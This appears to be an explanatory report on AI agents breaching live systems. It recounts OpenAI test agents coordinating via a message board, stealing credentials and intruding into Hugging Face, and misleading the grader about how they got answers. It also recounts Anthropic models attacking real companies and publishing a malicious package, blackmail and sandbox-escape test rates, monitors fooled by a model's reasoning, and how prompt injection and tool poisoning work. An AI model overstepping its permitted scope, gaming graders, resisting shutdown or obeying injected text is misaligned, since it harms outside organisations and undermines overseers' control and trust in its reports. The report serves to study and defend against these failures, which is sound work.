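### Warning signs from April to July

As far as OpenAI knows, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it didn't have, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

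On May 13, an agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face credential that was exposed on the internet. On May 26, agents found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion, but it involved most of the same elements.

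On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using the service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and it continued until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the hole the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7.

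OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at that point. The repair fixed the flaw, but many of the agents still had tasks they couldn't complete when the tests resumed, so they still had a reason to look for flaws.

### From one request for ideas to 1,200 agents

An agent reached the public internet a few minutes after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC). The first runs in METR's transcripts after testing resumed had begun about three hours earlier. Later that day, some agents started leaving each other messages in Artifactory again.

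One agent started the board that most of the agents came to use. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was assigned could never reveal the flag. It had noticed that it could create folders in the package service and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They set up personal mailboxes and agreed on words for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

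About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent went on to organise hundreds of others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Within hours of the board's start, agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking its target. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper about the check on whether an attack used the assigned flaw, and they concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they submitted a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had apparently left that check out, so any of these agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

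The agents kept writing about the check and choosing actions that made sense only if it existed, so they "believed" in it in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance. The belief was a fair inference from the paper but wrong, and much of what they did over the next few days depended on it. Agents worked hard to mislead the automated grader about how they had obtained their answers, although the trials METR found were small.

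### The intrusion

On July 9, agents took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Modal's own platform was not affected, but the application gave the agents an easier way to reach other sites. The same morning, the agent that had founded the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face.

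On the morning of July 10, an agent found working credentials, 14 by OpenAI's count, in a public dataset and posted them on the board for other agents to use. During the rest of the day, some agents asked for access to private datasets, and a few received it. Others tried to open accounts but failed.

Before 5 a.m. the next day, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files, including credentials for the company's production systems. Other agents repeated the method and shared what they got. METR found that participation among agents already active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%, as hundreds of them dropped other projects to join.

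Shortly after four that afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face production server for the first time. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from that one server to administrator-level access across several of the company's *clusters* (groups of machines managed together).

About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers (the servers that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging system. On July 13, they changed one of the private repositories and submitted the change for inclusion in the company's code, but it was never released.

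By then the attack had mostly ended. At around 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

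On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different incident, in which agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, partly by reusing material earlier agents had left in Artifactory. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack, and it had come across the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, eight days after the agents lost access.

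This sequence makes it hard to know how long OpenAI would otherwise have taken to connect the agents to the attack. The board had been running for over a week, and OpenAI's staff had seen an earlier version of it in June, but the connection came from an unrelated alert and a victim's investigation.

### Were the agents looking for answers or for the scorer?

OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". On this account, they attacked Hugging Face because it might host the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so they could get a passing mark on tasks that had no legitimate solution.

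METR's main evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of July 11. Another AI model read their transcripts and labelled every reason it found for joining, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
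| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows add up to 186, so at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both reasons, and the disagreement is mostly about which reason mattered more. When the model had to choose one primary reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

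METR's account seems stronger for July 11. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they would not have expected to find a solution to steal. They could also already produce the flag, but thought they still needed a way past the check. OpenAI gives no comparable count of motives, though its explanation better fits some earlier episodes, such as one in May when an agent went to Hugging Face for a missing file.

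The agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Such files could contain solutions or clues about scoring, so the download doesn't show which the agents wanted.

The difference has a practical side. If the agents were after answers, keeping the answers somewhere safer would have removed their reason to attack. If they were after the scorer, it would not have, and a sentence in the instructions explaining how scoring worked might have mattered more. (Such a sentence would have had its own cost, since the agents could then have handed in the flags they had worked out.)

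On either account, the agents seem to have gained nothing from the attack. They often had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help and joined hoping to find something useful. Some thought that the scorer or the practice targets might run on Hugging Face's machines, but METR couldn't find out why they thought so. The chief coordinator considered this unlikely but had other agents look anyway, and it seems to have lost interest when they found no connection. METR never saw the agents find the general way past the scorer that they were looking for. OpenAI wasn't running the check that led to this serious intrusion.

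### What each action was for

Most of the actions in the incident individually served a simple sub-goal of getting information, access or help, though together they can look like a single planned campaign.

| Action | Sub-goal | How it was meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a request on the board | Help from others | Another agent might have the same task or know a way around the problem. |
| Reaching the internet | Information | Public pages might explain the flaw, the target or the test. |
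| Taking over the application on Modal | Access | It reached outside sites more easily than the package service did. |
| Collecting Hugging Face credentials | Access | Some records of earlier tests were restricted. |
| Entering Hugging Face's servers | Information | Private files might reveal how the scorer worked or contain solutions. |
| Spreading to more servers and accounts | Access | Wider control might lead to more files, or to the practice targets. |
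| Sharing credentials and tools | Help for others | Agents with different tasks faced the same obstacle. |

Instrumental convergence predicts something like this. The agents had hundreds of different tasks but pursued the same few things because those things were useful for nearly every task. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials in general are the closest match, since they were collecting these before they had a specific use for them.

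Self-preservation, a standard entry on lists of convergent sub-goals, fits much less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. The coordinator had "recruiters" look for agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large budget also agreed to stop early, reasoning that its prospects were already close to nothing.

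In another case, an agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. METR thinks the first agent probably went ahead but couldn't confirm this.

Part of the explanation is that many of these agents had already seen a flag produced the wrong way and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it whatever they did, so they had nothing to lose by stopping. But that doesn't explain why they would help the others. One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI's training in collaboration might be the reason, but METR's investigation did not cover this.

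### The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope

Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that the user had authorised work on the target server but not on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged the same limit but argued for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

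This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agents had misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In the earlier rule for a single task, *c* is the weight a system places on staying within the rules. Here *c* was usually too small to stop an agent that saw no legitimate way to pass, but it wasn't always zero. One agent found that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using other stolen credentials.

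Another agent discovered that it could send email from the application on Modal and considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset, but it asked on the board first. An agent called 38148C vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. An agent with the same name had found the exposed credentials and later the first way into Hugging Face's servers. If they were the same agent, it treated contacting a stranger under false pretences as more serious than breaking into a company.

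METR also reports that one agent declined to join after finding a Hugging Face account that another agent seemed to control. It inferred that the account had been used to upload malicious datasets and decided to stay away. The evidence is a single short passage, which METR had to paraphrase. METR doesn't name the agent or report what it did afterwards, so it is unclear whether the agent kept to its decision.

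No agent warned a person, either. METR had a model search all of its transcripts for attempts to do so, and it found only three to six agents that had considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board used by the group carrying out the attack.

### Excited language in the transcripts

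The published transcripts contain many exclamations. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and another wrote "BOOM!" when its attack on a Hugging Face server worked. Readers could easily picture a crowd of excited hackers.

But training on human writing would produce such exclamations whether or not a model felt anything, so they are no better evidence of feeling than a model's other statements about itself. They are still useful to an investigator reconstructing events, because they tend to mark the points where an agent discovered a new route and changed what it was doing.

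The examples are also a poor sample. Analysis agents picked out many of them because something notable was happening, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning. Several of the paraphrased examples use the bracketed word "Excitement" to describe the original's tone, so readers can't see what the model wrote.

The passage that is hardest to read dispassionately comes from the agent that had tried to delay its experiment. While it waited, it did what it called an "emotional check" and wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget. It then decided that fairness required it to go on. A person who wrote this would be describing a feeling, but the agent has no gut, and the phrase comes from people. In the agent's reasoning, the phrase stood for one consideration against the experiment, which other considerations outweighed.

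### How far the evidence can be trusted

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and had seven agreed questions to answer about events between June 26 and July 13. Their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test what it would have done under different instructions.

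OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. They acknowledge that some of their judgement calls took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings.

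The greater difficulty was the amount of material. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than a million message board entries. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analyzing agents did not plainly call this deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies from the analyzing agents but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

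These problems affect some findings more than others. METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and it believes it identified the agents behind six more. So the transcripts probably cover nearly all of the agents involved. Hugging Face's investigation independently supports the link to OpenAI. The findings about motive are weaker because they depend on a model's reading of what other models wrote.

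The agents were also running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so we can't tell from the incident how often a customer's agent would do the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions from Codex, its programming agent, and the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Nobody else has reported checking these results. Even if the same reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents in July, about 7 would still have attacked, and a single agent had found the credentials and posted them for the rest.

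## What other agents have done on live systems

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led other developers to search their own records, where they found more break-ins. Most happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises or similar security tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a flag. The table also includes two accidents from ordinary use. It excludes cases in which criminals directed agents, because those agents were following instructions.

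| Case | Task | Access | Action | Damage | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (January 2026) | Capture the flag | Internet, by mistake | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort the task | Administrator access; exposure of one person's data | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Capture the flag | Internet, by mistake | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Loss of credentials and user data; deletion of records | Anthropic, in July |
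| Claude Mythos 5 | Capture the flag | Internet, by mistake | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems ran it; the model entered a security company's database | PyPI's security systems removed the package; Anthropic found the cause in July |
| Anthropic research model | Capture the flag | Internet, by mistake | Broke into systems near its target on the network | Loss of files; a remote-control script left behind | Anthropic, in July |
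| OpenAI agents, Australia (June 2026) | Unclear | Internet | Entered a Medicare statistics portal | Exposure of non-public files | OpenAI, which took 84 days to tell the agency |
| Meta model (disclosed August 2026) | Security test | Internet, by mistake | Broke into an outside organisation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Several agents, India (advisory of October 2026) | Research and testing | Internet and exposed credentials | Entered companies' live systems | Exposure of personal and confidential records | The developers |
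| Claude Mythos 5, AISI test (reported August 2026) | Security test | Internet, on purpose | Took unauthorised actions, including social engineering | Unclear | AISI |
| Replit's agent (July 2025) | Building an application | The user's live database | Deleted the database | Temporary loss of business records | The user |
| Google's Gemini CLI (July 2025) | Moving files | The user's computer | Overwrote the files | Loss of the files | The user |

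### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. All three occurred in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

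In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice machine, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

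Claude Mythos 5 went to much more trouble. It had found a document telling the fictional company's new programmers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. No such package existed, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it. Each step then required another:

1. Publishing the package required a PyPI account.
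2. The account required an email address.
3. The email provider required a phone number.
4. The phone number cost money, so the model tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency.

None of the ways of paying worked, so Mythos 5 found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published the package. During the hour or so that the package was online, 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 collected the company's credentials and used them to enter its database. Mythos 5 had not chosen this company as a target and did not know the company existed when it published the package.

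The model selected its own means to an end on live systems. Nobody assigned it the sub-goal of finding cryptocurrency, and its only use for money was to buy a phone number.

The third incident began when the practice machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. Anthropic's unreleased research model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 addresses, and broke into systems that it took to be other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

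Anthropic published a longer assessment on September 9 that added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In one of those runs, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model gained administrator access and read one person's data.

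Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four incidents, the models kept working on their assigned exercise. They did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done, which makes these cases simpler than the Hugging Face attack.

### Other developers' agents

Irregular also tested the Google and Meta models that got into outside systems. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed a model had broken into another organisation during a security evaluation and said a misconfiguration was to blame. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* mentions similar disclosures by Google.

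OpenAI's agents reached a wider range of sites. On September 24, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that they had entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that they accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days after the agents got in. Anthropic took longer in the earliest of its three July cases, which dates from April. It did not contact the organisations until July 27.

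The next day OpenAI said that its agents had also interacted in unanticipated ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not consider any of these actions breaches. OpenAI also identified 53 cases in which images supplied by ChatGPT users had ended up on image-hosting sites.

Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The agents' purpose is unclear, but taking over a whole wiki goes well beyond the single dishonest Wikipedia edit that the WebGPT researchers had worried about.

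On October 15 the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about agents that had entered Indian organisations' live systems. AI developers had reported these cases to the agency themselves. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that the agents read business records using credentials the organisations had left exposed in places such as public code. In some cases, agents found the same credential again and reused it in a separate operation.

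Mint reports that no affected organisation had detected the access, as does ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026). Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, writes that "most" were unaware. An agent that logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

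### Accidents in ordinary use

The two accidents in the table happened to customers rather than testers. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it.

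The other customer asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed. Each file it tried to move then overwrote the previous one.

The agent lost the files by mistake. Destroying them did not help complete the task, and checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss. Lemkin's case was also mostly a mistake, although the agent did disregard an instruction. Neither agent was trying to get around an obstacle, whereas Mythos 5 was when it looked for a phone number.

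Some of the behavior that OpenAI disclosed on September 16 is consistent with models trying to complete a task. According to Mother Jones, it included covering up mistakes and making up data. Hiding a mistake can help a model get a report accepted, and making up data can help it finish the report.

### Criminals who direct agents

*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromising 27 organisations and stealing over 600,000 card records. That is probably more damage than in any of the cases in the table, but it happened because a person wanted the card numbers, not because of how the agents selected their actions.

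CERT-In found in its own investigations that criminals were using publicly available attack software built around AI agents, which cut the time from first entry to final damage from days to a few hours. Organisations that only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

The same security holes, such as exposed passwords, let in both a thief's agent and one that is trying to pass a test, so a company can protect itself without knowing which it faces. The distinction matters more to developers. Anthropic had set the tasks in all of its own incidents, so refusing service to criminals would not have prevented any of them.

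### Where "tens of thousands" comes from

In late September, several outlets reported that tens of thousands of AI security incidents were under investigation. The figure comes from unnamed sources cited in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on September 26. The sources described incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

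That category is much broader than breaches and includes failed attempts to get past a safeguard, as well as tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. Most incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. But some happened outside testing, and Mills's sources thought the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

OpenAI has published a smaller and firmer number. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This is not a count of successful break-ins either, and it may rise because OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

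### How often does it happen?

Calculating a rate from these counts, as from METR's catalogue of incidents, requires the total number of runs. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 10% for 200,000 runs and 2% for a million.

Anthropic published the total number of runs, 141,006, and the three July incidents involved 6 of them, or about 1 in 23,500. BTW Media warns against using the total to estimate how often such incidents happen. The 141,006 runs used different models and tests, and many may have given the agent no reason to look elsewhere. The search also missed the January case.

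Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. There Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. That is nearly 19,000 times the rate in the July search, yet both figures can be correct. The overall rate is roughly the product of three shares:

- *a*, the share of runs in which the agent can reach real outside systems;
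- *b*, the share of those in which it can't complete the task legitimately;
- *d*, the share of those in which it then goes outside the task.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 1 in 100, *b* is 1 in 50 and *d* is 0.8. The product is 0.00016, or 1 run in 6,250. A company could truthfully report that rate even though its agent attacks outsiders in four out of five cases where it is stuck and has the means. If the company gave the agent internet access in every run, the rate would rise a hundredfold even though the model hadn't changed.

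AISI's August 2026 study is more useful, because AISI chose the conditions and counted the runs. It gave agents internet access in 122 runs, with *safety classifiers* (software that detects and blocks dangerous requests) switched off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs (8% of runs). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 14%, if the runs are independent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a Claude agent used social engineering during this testing.

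In September, AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, entirely in simulation. The model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that others install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. Mythos 5's package was the same kind of attack, but on the real internet.

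Experiments from 2025 produced more alarming figures, but they tested older models in a less realistic setting. Anthropic gave models access to the email of a fictional company, where they could read that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

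Later models still take harmful actions in tests built around the 2026 incidents, though less often than Mythos 5 did. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In every case, they first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say how they would act on a real network. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. This was a different test, so the lower rate may not reflect an improvement.

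All the published cases also came to light because somebody looked. Anthropic and OpenAI keep transcripts and have searched millions of them. A small business that leaves an agent running overnight probably doesn't do this, and if the agent uses a stranger's password, the stranger may not notice either.

### Were misconfigured tests to blame?

Anthropic first explained its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A model had instructions to break into something and a false assurance that nothing it could reach was real. The instructions did not say which systems were in scope, and the tests ran without the safeguards that protect customers. Isolating the tests properly would have prevented all the incidents.

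This explains how the agents got the opportunity, and it is a strong reason not to assume a customer's agent would behave the same way. In September, however, Anthropic withdrew part of the explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now describes two faults in the models. *Biased reasoning* is reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness* is continuing even when someone could get hurt.

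Anthropic tested for bias by showing the evidence to separate copies of each model, one piece at a time. The research model's copy judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet. The research model itself, which had a task to finish during the exercise, had read only 31% of the same evidence that way.

Mythos 5 did worse. It inferred that its environment was staged partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. When researchers edited its transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

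Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools' output suggested that the environment was real. That could be the kind of mismatch that Grey and Segerie call deception. But the tools sometimes produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The research model stopped on its own, which made it look better, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and an 82% chance within 300. If its decisions were all based on the same mistaken conclusion, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which scenario is closer to the truth.

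Some small changes to the tests greatly changed how the models behaved. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task, without penalty if it had a valid reason, the model gave up every time within four turns of its target shutting down. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised also made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. The effect of the exit command supports Knox's point about giving honest agents failing marks.

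AISI's study is the best evidence that misconfiguration doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. In another example, on September 20, an OpenAI model in training got around a network filter and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic "kill switch" failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours.

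The other half of the objection, that the safeguards were off, is stronger. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and those on its programming agent would have blocked two of them. However, monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they too accepted its argument that everything was simulated.

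### Investigations and responsibility

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular built the exercises.

CERT-In's advisory focuses more on the organisations whose systems the agents entered, though it also makes recommendations for developers. It traces the incidents to conventional security lapses, such as passwords in public code and old services left open to the internet. A company that leaves a password in public is careless, but it hasn't given anyone permission to use it.

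The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, rated three of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. The institute asks what standards should govern monitoring and disclosure, both of which depend largely on the companies for now. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cybersecurity threats until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025, as Mother Jones points out.

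## How text from outside can redirect a connected model

In the cases so far, agents went wrong while doing tasks their own developers or users had set. An outsider can also give a model a new task by writing something the model will read. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form.

When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, the page goes into the same prompt as the developer's instructions, the plugin descriptions and the user's request. The software around the model marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the model processes everything as a single sequence of *tokens* (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next, so words in the web page can influence that prediction just as the user's words do.

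Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. A website might ask for a visitor's name and insert the answer into a command for its database. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, a carelessly built site will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's answer separately, so that the database can never run the answer.

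The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned developers not to expect that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, points out that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

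### An email summary, step by step

Suppose Tom has connected a chatbot to his email and his calendar, and his colleague Priya decides to play a joke on him.

1. Tom asks for a summary of the morning's email.
2. The model writes a call to the email plugin, and the software adds twelve messages to the prompt.
3. One of them is from Priya. Below some news about a meeting, she has written an instruction, addressed to any AI assistant, to put "buy Priya a cake" in the calendar for Friday.
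4. The prompt now contains Tom's request for a summary, a description of a calendar service, and Priya's instruction. A well-trained model will probably just write the summary. But training has also rewarded it for following instructions, so it may write a call to the calendar.
5. If it does, the software sends the call. The calendar service checks that the request comes from Tom's account, which it does, and makes the entry.
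6. The model writes its summary, which may not mention the entry.

Tom loses the price of a cake. If his second plugin made payments, the same steps could cost him much more.

A rule that the model must never act on anything in an email could protect Tom, but it would make the assistant much less useful to him. If Priya writes that the meeting now starts at three, he may well want the model to update his calendar. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions in content, but they also follow instructions that don't come from their user. To act on the meeting and ignore the cake, the model has to judge what Tom would want, and it will sometimes be wrong.

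### The first systematic accounts

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. He worries that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they don't much mind if someone tricks a chatbot into embarrassing its maker.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone who never uses the victim's chatbot. They called these attacks *indirect* prompt injection, and the US government's CAISI also calls them agent hijacking.

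Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can leave it on a public web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it into a chat. A short instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In their tests of the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page affected the model even when the reader could not see them. They also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4.

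"Not What You've Signed Up For", a 2023 paper, takes its list of possible consequences from conventional computer security, including data theft, fraud, break-ins and false summaries. It singles out assistants that can both read and send email, because an injected instruction could make one assistant forward the instruction to other people's assistants, spreading like a computer worm.

Greshake and colleagues also noticed that an attacker might not have to plan the attack in detail. Given only a goal, a model might work out which searches to run or how to persuade the user. They based this on informal observation of early 2023 models and expected later ones to show more autonomy. Developers have since rewarded persistence in training, which makes this expectation more plausible, because an agent that works around obstacles for its user can do the same for an attacker.

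Later that year, Iqbal and colleagues published a study of ChatGPT plugins in which the plugin itself could be the source of the attack. A plugin has a more privileged position than someone sending an email, because its description is in the prompt before the user types anything.

### Malicious tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol has the same weakness, because the descriptions of a server's tools also go into the prompt. Security researchers call an attack through these descriptions *tool poisoning*.

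Suppose a user connects a free weather service. Most of its description explains how to request a forecast, but one line tells the model to praise a certain brand of umbrella in any email it writes. Because that line is in the prompt, it may affect emails the model sends through a different tool, even if the model never calls the weather service. A thief could use the same method to ask for something more valuable than advertising.

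Reading the description before connecting the service gives only partial protection, because the provider runs the server and can change the description later. OpenAI's 2023 plugin store prohibited such changes, but a server that a user finds on the internet may have no reviewer.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data through somebody else's agent:

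- access to private data, such as an inbox or a company's files;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

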